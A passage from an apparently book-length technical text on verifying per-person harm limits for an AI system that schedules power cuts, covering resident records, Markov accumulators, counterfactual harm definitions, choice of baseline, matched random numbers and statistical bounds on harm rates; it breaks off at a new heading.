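Tracking is harder over long periods. *WaspMOT* (2026) tested five methods on long recordings of tiny wasps and found that they could not reliably keep identities consistent, even when given every wasp's exact position in each frame. A model of the power cuts has to track each resident for a month, and an error rate of 2.5 percent per arrival is 25 times the risk that the limit allows each resident for that whole month.

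### What to record about each person

Even if a model identifies every resident correctly, it needs more information about each one than a name. So far, the 8-hour limit has applied to the hours when a resident's street has no power. If the region instead counted only the hours that a resident personally spends without power, the model would need several variables for each person.

| Variable | Example | Possible error without it |
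|---|---|---|
| Exposure | the street where the person is at each hour | The model counts cuts at the wrong address |
| Vulnerability | a backup battery and its current charge | The model treats protected and unprotected people alike |
| Accumulated harm | hours lost so far this month | The model misses harm from several short cuts |
| Ties to other people | a carer whose home the person can go to | The model assumes help that may not be available |

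The battery's charge matters as well as its size. For example, a resident with a 4-hour battery might face two 7-hour power cuts. If the battery recharges fully between the cuts, the resident loses 3 hours of power each time, or 6 in total. If the second cut comes before the battery has recharged at all, the resident loses 3 hours and then 7, and the total of 10 is over the limit.

Ties between people make one person's risk depend on someone else's circumstances. Suppose a disabled resident can spend any power cut at a carer's home if the carer has power. The resident then goes without power only when both their streets do. If each street is without power in a given hour with probability 0.003, the chance that both are is 0.000009 if their cuts are independent and 0.003 if the system always cuts them together. A model that stores each person's risk separately cannot distinguish these cases.

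Some harms also need a different threshold for each person. Eight hours without power may inconvenience one resident but kill another who uses a ventilator. The specification can give each person their own threshold hᵢ, which the model must then record.

### Testing whether the record is enough

A person's record is sufficient if any two people with the same record and the same situation in the rest of the model face the same risk of exceeding the threshold. Otherwise, the record leaves out something that affects that risk.

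Suppose the record contains only the resident's street. Near the end of the month, Anna and Ben both live on Mill Street, but Anna has already lost 7 hours at her old address and Ben has lost none. A 2-hour cut would put Anna over the limit and leave Ben well within it. The record therefore fails the test. Adding a count of hours lost so far fixes this particular failure.

The model also has to include anything about a person that the AI system's policy uses. For example, if the policy uses payment history to choose which homes to cut off, two residents who differ only in payment history face different risks.

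If a modeller cannot record a relevant detail, the alternative is to assume its worst possible value. Write z for what the record contains, u for what it omits and R(z, u) for the resulting risk. The verifier then uses

R̄(z) = the largest value of R(z, u) over every possible u.

The actual risk cannot be higher than R̄(z), so a verifier that checks R̄(z) ≤ r remains sound. This follows Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI, under which a world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

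Averaging over the missing detail would give only a marginal guarantee, meaning one that holds on average. Suppose 60 percent of the residents with a certain record have batteries and a risk of 0.0001, while the other 40 percent have no battery and a risk of 0.002. The average risk, 0.00086, is below the limit, but the residents without batteries face twice the permitted risk.

A workable rule is to average over events that happen after the month begins and take the worst case over facts that are already settled, such as who owns a battery. A model should not use every fact that affects a person, because a model given next week's weather and every equipment failure in advance would assign each resident a risk of either 0 or 1. One could object to taking the worst case on the grounds that 0.00086 is the right figure for each resident, given what the operator knows.

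This rule is sometimes too strict. A hidden crack in a cable is a settled fact, but if the verifier assumed a cracked cable under every street, almost no policy would pass. The people who write the specification therefore need to state for which unknown facts the verifier should assume the worst case and for which it may use probabilities.

### Counting hours in a Markov model

In a Markov model, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A Markov model of the grid might record which streets are dark now but not how many hours each resident has already been without power. To check the limit for one resident, the modeller adds that resident's total hours to the state as an accumulator.

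Let s be the state of the grid and c the resident's hours without power so far, starting at 0. Let d(s′) be 1 if the resident has no power in the next state s′ and 0 otherwise. At each hour, the model moves from s to s′ and updates the count:

c′ = the smaller of c + d(s′) and 9.

The count can stop at 9 because the bound depends only on whether the total passes 8. This keeps the state small, but the model no longer records how far over the limit someone goes. Electricity Canada points out a similar weakness in the index CELID-8, which does not improve when a company shortens a power cut from 48 hours to 10 but does when it shortens one from 9 hours to 7.

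The verifier can now calculate the risk by working backwards. Let Vₜ(s, c) be the probability that the resident finishes the month over the limit, given state s and count c after t hours. At the end of the month, V₇₂₀(s, c) is 1 if c = 9 and 0 otherwise. For every earlier hour,

Vₜ(s, c) = the sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s) × Vₜ₊₁(s′, c′).

The value V₀ for the starting state and a count of 0 is the resident's risk, P(Hᵢ > 8).

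Suppose two hours of the month remain, and a resident's street has an independent 1 percent chance of losing power in each. If the resident has already lost 8 hours of power, losing one more would breach the limit, so the risk is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. If they have lost 7, they would have to lose both remaining hours, so the risk is 0.01² = 0.0001. If they have lost 6 or fewer, the risk is zero.

The formula assumes that the AI system ignores how many hours people have lost. If the system tries to spare people close to the limit, the probability of each cut depends on many residents' counts of lost hours. The state must then include all of those counts, which makes it far larger.

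An accumulator works only if the rest of the state predicts the next hour correctly. Suppose each hour has a 0.003 probability of being without power, independently of the others. The resident then loses an average of 2.16 hours a month and has about a 0.0004 probability of losing more than 8. If cuts instead start at random and always last 4 hours, with the same monthly average, three or more cuts in a month put the resident over the limit. The probability of that is about 0.018, more than 40 times as high, so the state also has to record whether a cut is under way and how long it has lasted.

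The choice of period also affects the accumulator. If the count returns to zero at the start of each month, a resident could lose 7 hours on the last day of one month and 7 on the first day of the next without a violation. A limit on any 720 consecutive hours would prevent this, but the model would have to store when each dark hour occurred to drop it from the count 720 hours later.

### When a value is unknown

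If the modeller does not know a variable's value, the model can store a set of possible values instead. Suppose a resident arrives halfway through the month from a neighbouring region that uses the same limit, and may have lost anything from 0 to 8 hours there. The model starts with the set {0, 1, …, 8} and adds 1 to every member after each dark hour. The verifier calculates the resident's risk for each starting value and uses the highest risk.

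The highest count does not always give the highest risk. If the AI system can see the true count and protects anyone who has lost 8 hours, a resident who has lost 5 may be in more danger, because the system might still give them a 4-hour cut. The verifier can skip the lower values only if the modeller proves that a higher count never reduces the risk.

It also matters whether the unknown value can change. Suppose a resident lives on either Mill Street or Station Road, and each street loses power for 5 hours at different times. A resident who stays at one address loses power for 5 hours in either case. A verifier that assumes the worse address separately for each hour would count 10 hours. That count is still a sound upper bound, and it also covers someone who moves back and forth, but the verifier may reject a policy that is safe for everyone who stays at one address.

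The same approach can handle doubts about identity. If three records each show 4 hours, there are five ways to divide them among people: all three may belong to different people, two may belong to one person and the third to another (which can happen in three ways), or all three may belong to one person. Only the last possibility breaks the limit, because two records together make exactly 8 hours, which is allowed. A verifier that considers every possibility would withhold the certificate until someone rules that one out. An open-universe model might instead give it a probability of 2 percent, which is still 20 times the permitted risk.

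## Choosing what each person's outcome is compared with

The 8-hour limit counts every hour a resident spends without power, whatever the cause. Suppose a storm brings down the only line to a farm and the repair takes 12 hours. The farmer goes over the limit, although no choice by the AI system could have prevented it. If storms alone give the farmer a monthly risk of 0.002, every policy violates the bound, including one that never cuts off the farm. To separate the storm's effects from the AI system's, the specification has to compare what happens to the farmer with what would have happened under another action or policy, called the baseline.

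The most widely discussed definition of harm in philosophy makes the same comparison: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this definition into a formula and shows how a limit without a comparison can fail. In one example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return that averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. The trade cannot leave her worse off, but an assistant that maximises her average return minus a penalty for variance never makes it, however large or small the penalty, because the penalty covers all swings in her return, including those the market would have caused anyway. An assistant does make the trade if it is instead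 penalised heavily enough for losses relative to what she would have received had it left the investment alone.

### Computing both outcomes for the same person

This comparison requires two outcomes for the same resident in the same month, one under the AI system's policy and one under the baseline. A model that gives only the probabilities of what happens next cannot produce both, but a structural causal model can. It consists of random background noise and equations that determine everything else from the noise and the policy. The modeller gets the second outcome by keeping the same noise values and changing the policy.

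For example, a transformer might fail in a given hour if U < p, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and p depends on the transformer's load. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) writes infections in a simulated epidemic in this form. Suppose p is 0.003 under the AI system's policy and 0.001 under the baseline. If U is below 0.001, the transformer fails either way. If U is between 0.001 and 0.003, it fails only under the AI system's policy, so the policy causes a failure with probability 0.002.

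Write Hᵢ(π) for resident i's hours without power under the AI system's policy π, and Hᵢ(π₀) for the hours under the baseline π₀ with the same noise. A comparative version of the per-person bound is

for every person i, P(Hᵢ(π) > 8 and Hᵢ(π₀) ≤ 8) ≤ r.

This bound is weaker than the original because it does not count long cuts that would have happened anyway. Like the original, it does not measure how far over the limit a resident goes, so a rise from 9 hours to 700 does not count as harm. A specification could instead define a resident's harm as the extra hours, Hᵢ(π) − Hᵢ(π₀), and limit the chance that these exceed some threshold.

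Transition probabilities alone do not determine the comparative risk. Suppose a monthly shortage forces the operator to cut off 20 of the region's 20,000 streets for 9 hours, and the operator has always chosen the streets by lottery. The AI system could replace the lottery in several ways.

| How the AI system chooses 20 streets | Each resident's risk under the old lottery | Each resident's risk under the AI system | Chance of going over 8 hours only because of the AI system |
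|---|---|---|---|
| The same streets that the old lottery would have drawn | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| A new, independent lottery | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000999 |
| For each street the old lottery would have drawn, the next unaffected street on a list | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If a resident's risk is p under the AI system and q under the baseline, the comparative risk can be anything from max(0, p − q) to min(p, 1 − q). For rare harms, the upper end is p. A sound verifier given only p and q must therefore assume p, so comparing with the baseline does not reduce the risk it attributes to the system.

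*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives formulas for ranges of this kind in Markov models with actions. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends them to models whose transition probabilities are uncertain. To get a single number instead of a range, the modeller has to choose specific equations, which data cannot fully confirm because each person lives through a given month only once.

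### Two definitions of counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues compare the action taken, a, with a default action, ā. Let x be the circumstances, y the outcome and U a measure of how well the person fares. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = the sum over all y\* of P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Here Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced. The model infers which noise values are consistent with what happened, then uses them to compute the outcome under the default action. Only cases in which the person would have fared better under the default action add to the harm. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it.

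The formula for an action's benefit is the formula for its harm with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's gain in expected utility over the default. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To change this, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how strongly to avoid harm. In their model of the drug aripiprazole, choosing a dose below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90 percent while losing only 2 percent of the treatment's effect.

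Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility d, a level of well-being that depends on context. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the person's utility is below d;
- for some alternative action, taking the actual action instead of the alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

In later work, Beckers and colleagues measure the amount of harm as the largest value, over all such alternatives, of

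max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where o is the actual outcome and o′ is the better one. They illustrate this with a waiter who can expect a $20 tip on a $100 bill. The customer has only $5 in cash and cannot pay a tip in any other way. Leaving $5 does not harm the waiter, because the customer had no better option. Leaving $1 does, and the harm is the missing $4.

The two accounts also differ in what counts as a cause. The formula of Richens and colleagues uses a but-for test, under which an action causes an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without the action. Beckers and colleagues use a broader definition that can hold some facts as they actually were. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack just before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. The heart attack fails the but-for test because he would have died without it. It counts as a cause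 under the broader definition because, if the model holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he survives without the heart attack.

### Two treatments with equal recovery rates

Both groups apply their definitions to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 percent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. With either treatment, 80 percent of patients survive.

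Richens and colleagues model each patient with three independent traits. Half of patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40 percent are resistant to Treatment 1 and 20 percent are allergic to Treatment 2. Patients given Treatment 1 die if they are resistant and not robust, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of patients. They would also have died untreated, so Treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills the 20 percent who are allergic. Half of them are robust and would have survived untreated, so Treatment 2 harms 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent of patients.

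Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to that of being cured and consider every alternative. Of the 20 percent of patients who die after Treatment 1, 80 percent would have survived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16 percent of all patients (0.2 × 0.8). The remaining 4 percent would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 2 harms all 20 percent who die after it, because it kills them before the disease can.

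Changing one part of the definition at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Comparison | Harmed by Treatment 1 | Harmed by Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test against no treatment | 0% | 10% |
| But-for test against every alternative | 16% | 16% |
| Broader definition of cause, every alternative | 16% | 20% |

Adding the other treatment as an alternative raises both figures to 16 percent. The broader definition then adds the 4 percent whom Treatment 2 kills but who would have died under any option.

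Beckers and colleagues object that, if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody never counts as causing harm. By that measure, leaving patients untreated is better than giving them Treatment 2, even though 50 percent of untreated patients die, compared with 20 percent of those given Treatment 2. They also point out that the default action can never count as harmful. If the default is to follow guidelines that recommend a drug, a patient who dies from a rare allergic reaction to it does not count as harmed.

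Richens and colleagues reply that an action is trivially no worse than itself, and that the right default depends on the question. The default is no treatment when asking whether a drug is harmful, and giving Treatment 1 when asking whether a doctor was negligent in withholding it. They think the 16 percent figure comes from confusing harming patients with failing to help them, since Treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would.

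They also argue that using the broader definition of cause leads to counting harm where there is none. In their example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead, so the soldier dies either way. But the broader definition holds fixed that the second sniper did not fire, which makes the officer's inaction a cause of death.

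Some statisticians doubt that such distinctions should affect treatment. As Beckers and colleagues describe, Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating patients whenever doing so raises their average chance of recovery. By that measure, the two treatments are equally good. Mueller and Pearl would give extra weight to patients whom treatment makes worse off.

For the power cuts, the formula of Richens and colleagues is more practical because the verifier needs only one extra policy to compare with. The broader definition requires a search over alternative actions and over facts to hold fixed, which can take time exponential in the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most real cases to involve few variables. They also note that the but-for test often suffices and removes the search over facts. But the search over actions remains, and an operator with 20,000 streets has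 2^20,000 sets of streets it could cut off in a single hour.

### Four baselines for the power cuts

Suppose a resident called Anna loses power for 12 hours in a month under the AI system. Whether the system harmed her, and by how much, depends on the baseline her outcome is compared with.

| Baseline | Anna's hours under the baseline | Extra hours under the AI system | Over 8 hours only because of the AI system? |
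|---|---|---|---|
| No AI action: nobody sheds load and the whole grid fails | 30 | 0 | no |
| The existing rota | 10 | 2 | no |
| The available policy with the fewest total hours of cuts | 6 | 6 | yes |
| A fixed entitlement to no more than 8 hours | 8 | 4 | yes |

If the baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing, as in ARIA's plans, the system could leave Anna without power for 30 hours and still not count as harming her. A developer could exploit this by removing the manual controls that operators used before. Doing nothing would then be disastrous, so almost any policy would look like an improvement.

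The existing rota is a more realistic baseline, but using it permits any unfairness already in it. If the rota always cuts off Mill Street first, the AI system would be allowed to keep doing so. An operator could also make the rota harsher just before introducing the AI system. If the baseline is updated every year, the system could add one hour a month to Mill Street's cuts each year without ever being more than one hour a month worse than the baseline. After ten years, residents would lose ten more hours a month than they did at the start.

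The best available policy is a stricter standard, but someone has to decide what "best" means. The policy with the fewest total hours of cuts might put nearly all of them on one weak line, and an AI system that did the same would pass the comparison. The result also depends on which options count as available. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer allowed the car only two options, hitting the fence or carrying on into a worse crash, so hitting the fence looks justified. Bob says he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. Similarly, a grid operator could make the AI system look better by leaving out options such as paying factories to use less power.

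A fixed entitlement needs no second run of the model. It works much like a default utility, and an entitlement of 8 hours is the same as the original limit, so it has the same problem with storms. It also lets the AI system cut off power for 8 hours to a resident who would have had no cuts under the rota. In a severe shortage, the entitlement may be impossible to honour. If the grid is short by 9,000,000 person-hours, the average resident loses 9 hours, so some residents must lose more than 8.

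Whoever decides what a person is entitled to also decides how much harm to excuse. Beckers and colleagues observe that not tipping a waiter harms him in the United States, where waiters expect a tip, but not in European countries where they don't, even though the action and its effects are the same in both places.

An operator could make these baselines harder to exploit by fixing them before developing the AI system and requiring the system to pass against more than one of them. For example, the specification could keep the 8-hour limit and also cap the chance that a resident loses over 4 hours more than they would have under the original rota.

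Another loophole appears when two systems can each cause the same harm. Suppose the AI system cuts off Mill Street, but a neighbouring grid's controller would have done so a minute later. By the but-for test, the AI system has done no harm. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. They hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed. She stole nothing, so without Alice's theft Bob would have kept his clubs. But they do not always hold the other person's behaviour fixed. If Alice shoots Bob to save him from being tortured to death by Eve, the comparison has to include what Eve would have done.

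Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result. For the power cuts, the specification could remove this freedom by naming one baseline for both controllers in advance.

### Why the baseline must cover everyone

When supply is short, sparing one street means cutting off another, so comparing each resident's outcome with what would have happened if the AI system had spared their street gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. If the system must cut off 20 streets of 50 people each, each of the 1,000 residents would have been better off if it had spared their street. The same is true of any other 20 streets, so every policy appears to harm 1,000 people. Considering every alternative separately for each person, as Beckers and colleagues do, leads to the same result if the default is an uninterrupted supply.

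The baseline therefore has to be a single policy for the whole region that obeys the same limits on supply. Suppose the rota would have cut off streets 21 to 40 for 9 hours and the AI system cuts off streets 1 to 20 instead. 1,000 residents are then worse off than under the rota and 1,000 are better off. The average time cut off does not change, but under the per-person bound, one resident's gain cannot offset another's loss.

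*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise shows that maximising expected outcomes does not guarantee individual safety. Its method estimates the counterfactual harm at each data point, subtracts a penalty for that harm from the recorded outcome, and learns a policy from the adjusted data. It measures how often harm occurs and how large the losses are. But limiting a harm rate that averages over people gives only a marginal guarantee.

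One person's treatment can also affect others indirectly. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) simulated a circumcision programme that reduces men's risk of catching HIV. In a few pairs of runs with matched noise, continuing the programme set off chains of events that led to more infections than ending it. In the power-cut region, sparing Mill Street might overload a transformer that fails the next day and blacks out Station Road. A comparison that changed only a Station Road resident's own cuts would miss this, so both runs have to include the whole region.

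### Running two copies of the model

To check the comparative bound exactly, a verifier can build a model with two copies of the region. One follows the AI system's policy and the other follows the baseline, and both receive the same noise. The backward calculation for a single resident then needs two grid states, s and s₀, and two counts of hours without power, c and c₀. If u is the noise for the next hour,

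Vₜ(s, c, s₀, c₀) = the sum over all u of P(u) × Vₜ₊₁(s′, c′, s₀′, c₀′),

where u determines the next state in both copies. At the end of the month, V is 1 if c = 9 and c₀ ≤ 8, and 0 otherwise. The value at the start is the chance that the resident goes over 8 hours only because of the AI system.

The second copy squares the number of states. A grid with 1,000 states and a count from 0 to 9 gives 10,000 combinations in one copy and 100 million in two.

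Algorithms that exploit a model's structure can reduce the computation. Their running time depends mainly on the model's treewidth, a measure of how densely its variables connect, and grows exponentially with it. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022) prove in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* that if one copy of the model has treewidth w, the two-copy model has treewidth at most 2w + 1. The two-copy check therefore takes at most roughly the square of the ordinary check's running time. With yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 20, the number of steps per variable could rise from about a million to about 2 trillion. Han and colleagues found that the average gap in randomly generated models can be smaller than in this worst case.

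Simulation avoids the squaring, because two runs take only about twice as long as one. However, it is hard to give both runs the same noise. Modellers usually start them from the same seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of random draws, but the runs can still use the same draw for different events. Suppose the baseline cuts off Mill Street and the model draws a random number for how long reconnection takes. The AI system keeps Mill Street connected, so its run skips that draw, and every later event gets the number that the event before it got in the baseline run. A transformer on Station Road might then fail in only one run, although the AI system's choice had no effect on it. Buffalo and colleagues show that this creates a causal link in the program that the scientific model does not contain.

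Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "Station Road transformer, failure, hour 412". Skipping one event then leaves the random numbers for the others unchanged. One suitable generator runs about 5 percent faster than a widely used one, and another takes about twice as long, though building complicated labels adds time. People also need labels that match between runs. A baby born in only one run must not get a label that belongs to someone else in the other, so Buffalo and colleagues suggest deriving a child's label from the parent's label and the order of birth.

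The labels must not include anything that the AI system's policy changes, such as how many streets are dark, or the noise will differ between runs again. They must also include enough detail, such as the hour, or the transformer would get the same random number all month. A modeller can test the program by adding an intervention that uses extra random numbers but has no effect. If any outcome changes, the noise no longer matches between runs, although passing the test does not prove that it always matches.

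What counts as the same event is a modelling choice that no program can make automatically. Suppose the AI system's policy sends a different repair crew to a fault than the baseline would have sent. Both crews get the same random number if the modeller treats chance in the repair as a property of the fault, but if it is treated as a property of the crew, they get different numbers and the comparison for affected residents is no longer well defined. Buffalo and colleagues make the same point about a patient who sees a different health worker in each run. Sharing the number is reasonable only if the model already includes every relevant difference between the two workers.

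Matched noise can also reduce the number of runs needed to estimate an average difference. Klein and colleagues simulated a programme to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth in a population of 100,000. Matching cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 38 when the programme reached 10 percent of births, but only by a factor of 3 when it reached 90 percent. In an epidemic model, matching cut the number more than tenfold when 5 percent of people received a vaccine, and by about 20 percent when 90 percent did. Matching helps most when the two policies differ little, so comparing the rota with an AI system that changes only a few of the rota's cuts would take fewer runs than comparing it with one that redraws the whole schedule.

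## What data can and cannot show about harm to one person

Suppose Mill Street loses power for 9 hours in March under the AI system. Records show how long each resident was without power, but nobody can observe how long they would have been without it that March under the old rota. The comparative bound depends on both outcomes, because it limits each resident's chance of going over 8 hours under the AI system when they would not have done so under the old rota.

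An experiment does not remove this problem. The operator could toss a coin each month to decide whether the AI system or the rota runs the whole grid. After enough months, the operator would know how often residents go over 8 hours under each policy, but not how often the AI system causes a long cut that the rota would have avoided.

### Limits on the share of people harmed

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) works out exactly how much such an experiment can reveal. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(0) under the existing option and Y(1) under a new one, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. Switching to the new option harms a person if Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. The shares of people who do well under the existing and new options are μ₀ and μ₁.

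Everyone whom the change harms does well under the existing option, so their share cannot exceed μ₀. They also all do badly under the new option, so their share cannot exceed 1 − μ₁. If fewer people do well under the new option, at least μ₀ − μ₁ of them must have gone from a good outcome to a bad one. Therefore

max{0, μ₀ − μ₁} ≤ share harmed ≤ min{μ₀, 1 − μ₁}.

These limits are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data equally well. Adding more participants to the experiment cannot narrow them.

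For example, suppose half of people do well under each of two options. Switching everyone from one to the other might affect nobody, or it might help half the population and harm the other half. The share harmed could be anything from 0 to 0.5, even though the average effect is zero.

Information about people can narrow the range. If a covariate (a characteristic such as age or type of housing) divides people into groups, the limits can be calculated within each group and then averaged over the groups to give limits for everyone. Suppose the success rate under both options is 0.9 in one half of the population and 0.1 in the other. The upper limit is min{0.9, 0.1} = 0.1 in the first half and min{0.1, 0.9} = 0.1 in the second, so the limit for the whole population falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

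Covariates can also prove that a change harms someone. Suppose the success rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in one half of the population and rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in the other. The average stays at 0.5, but the change must harm at least 20 percent of the first half, which is 10 percent of everyone.

Kallus found harm of this kind in an experiment comparing standard benefits, counselling from a public agency and counselling from private firms for French job seekers. A good outcome meant finding work within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling slightly raised the average employment rate, so a policymaker might well make the change, especially if it saved money. The lower limit on the share of people harmed was 0 without covariates, but using covariates raised it above 0, even after allowing for sampling error. The change must therefore leave some people unemployed who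 would have found work under private counselling. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. The data cannot identify the people harmed by any of these changes.

The range of possible harm rates often remains wide. In *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, Liang and Wu (2025) studied an HIV trial in which a good outcome was a rise in a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune health, after about 20 weeks. Taking two drugs instead of one raised the share of patients with a good outcome by 11.9 percentage points. When the analysis ignored patients' characteristics, the second drug could have harmed from 0 to 43.6 percent of patients. Grouping patients by their characteristics narrowed the range to 0.4 to 31.8 percent, but allowing for sampling error brought the lower limit back to 0. The trial therefore did not show that the second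 drug harmed anyone, but it could not rule out harm to almost a third of patients.

Liang and Wu prove that dividing people into finer groups never widens the true limits, and that four well-chosen groups are enough to make them as narrow as possible. Estimating the limits is harder. In one of their simulations, a change harmed 0.1 percent of people. When they put a simple algorithm's predictions for each person directly into the formulas, the ranges averaged 2.5 to 11.7 percent and never included the true value. The lower limit counts only the cases in which the new option looks worse, so random prediction errors look like harm. When they instead used the predictions to form groups and counted outcomes within each group, the ranges averaged 0.1 to 15.2 percent and included the true value 77 percent of the time.

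The upper and lower limits are equal only if, in every group, the outcome under at least one option is certain. This is rare in medicine but sometimes nearly true for power cuts.

### When no baseline is needed

A resident who goes over 8 hours only because of the AI system has still gone over 8 hours. So, for every resident i and every baseline π₀,

P(Hᵢ(π) > 8 and Hᵢ(π₀) ≤ 8) ≤ P(Hᵢ(π) > 8).

In practice, it makes sense to check the plain risk first. If that risk is at most r for every resident, the comparative bound also holds, and nobody has to choose a baseline or defend the equations that link the two outcomes.

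The rule does not help when the background risk is above r. Suppose a farmer's monthly risk from storms is 0.02 under the rota, and r is 0.001. The table shows what the two risks imply about the farmer's risk of new harm, meaning a long cut that the rota would have avoided.

| Risk under the rota | Risk under the AI system | Possible risk of new harm | Comparative bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0 to 0.0008 | met |
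| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | undecided |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 to 0.02 | undecided |
| 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.002 to 0.022 | violated |

In the third row, the AI system might change nothing for the farmer, or it might prevent every long cut that the rota would have caused and cause just as many in other months. The records would be the same in both cases.

Some statisticians narrow the range by assuming that a person who does well under one option is at least as likely as others to do well under the other. No experiment can test this assumption, and it barely narrows the range when harm is rare. In the third row, it lowers the upper limit from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

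A record of storms helps much more. Suppose the farmer's 0.02 comes entirely from months in which a storm brings down the only line to the farm, which puts the farmer over 8 hours under either policy. The AI system cannot cause new harm in those months. If the farmer's risk under the AI system is 0.0005 in the other 98 percent of months, the risk of new harm is at most 0.98 × 0.0005 = 0.00049, and the bound holds. But the record has to predict the background harm very well. If the rota would have kept the farmer within 8 hours in 5 percent of storm months, those months alone could add 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, which is the whole allowance. The policy must also not influence the variable that defines the groups. It cannot influence storms, but it might influence the number of repair crews on duty.

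The equations of a structural causal model would also narrow the farmer's range to a single number. The evidence for those equations has to come from knowing how the grid works. For example, an engineer knows that no switching plan can supply a farm whose only line is down.

### Limiting harm that nobody can observe

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) presents a method that uses the results of a randomised experiment to decide whom to treat. The method guarantees that a new person's chance of receiving a treatment that leaves them worse off than no treatment is at most a chosen limit. This guarantee holds for any sample size and does not depend on accurate predictions.

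The method uses proxy labels because it cannot count the people whom the treatment would harm. It flags people in the experiment as possibly harmed if they had the treatment and did badly, or did not have it and did well. This flags everyone whom the treatment would harm, because they do badly with it and well without it. It also flags many other people, so the number of flags overstates the harm.

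The method then works in three steps:

1. It trains a model on part of the data to score people by how promising they are to treat, for example by dividing the expected benefit by the worst-case risk of harm.
2. It sets aside other participants for calibration and counts how many flagged people among them score at least as well as the new person.
3. It adds 1 to this count, divides by the number of calibration participants plus 1, and treats the new person if the result is no higher than the limit.

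With 999 calibration participants and a limit of 2.5 percent, the method treats the new person if at most 24 flagged participants score as well or better.

If the flags were perfect, they would mark exactly those people whom the treatment would harm. With all 1,000 people ranked, including the new person, the method would treat the new person, if marked, only if they were among the 25 highest-ranked marked people. The new person is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that the method treats and harms them is at most 25 in 1,000. The extra flags, on people whom the treatment would not harm, only make the method less likely to treat, so this limit still holds.

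To avoid withholding treatment too often, Jin and Egami choose which participants to calibrate with. They use treated participants where the model predicts that few people do badly with the treatment, and untreated participants where it predicts that few do well without it. This picks the smaller of the two quantities in Kallus's upper limit, μ₀ and 1 − μ₁. If the predictions are wrong, the method may treat fewer people than it could, but the guarantee still holds.

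The guarantee also assumes that the outcome is either good or bad, that the new person comes from the same population as the participants, and that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome. Researchers must also know each participant's probability of treatment, as they do in a randomised experiment. For other data, they have to estimate these probabilities, and the guarantee then holds only approximately, in large samples, if either the model of who gets treated or the model of outcomes is accurate.

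Jin and Egami tested the method on an experiment in which an AI model either argued against a conspiracy theory that participants believed or had a neutral conversation with them. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards. The treatment harms someone who would have dropped below 50 after a neutral conversation but stays above it after the argument. The researchers set the limit at 2.5 percent and applied several rules to 667 participants kept out of the training and calibration data.

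| Rule | People treated | Estimated upper limit on share harmed | Estimated share with a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal method, aiming for good outcomes | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal method, aiming to treat many people | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |

The method met the limit and kept most of the benefit by leaving out about a tenth of the participants. But the estimates of harm are uncertain by about one percentage point, so the experiment does not firmly establish that treating everyone would break the limit.

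The method's guarantee is only marginal, so it offers little protection to the people treated. The rule that treats a random 2.5 percent of people would satisfy the guarantee even if the treatment harmed every one of them. The method can also concentrate the permitted harm in one group. In a simulation with three groups, the version designed to produce good outcomes mostly treated the group with the largest benefits, which also had the highest worst-case risk of harm.

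Jin and Egami suggest calibrating separately within a group to get a guarantee for that group, which requires enough data from each group. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the method cannot select anyone in a group for treatment until the group has at least 999 calibration participants, but a street in the invented region has only 50 residents.

### The dispute in precision medicine

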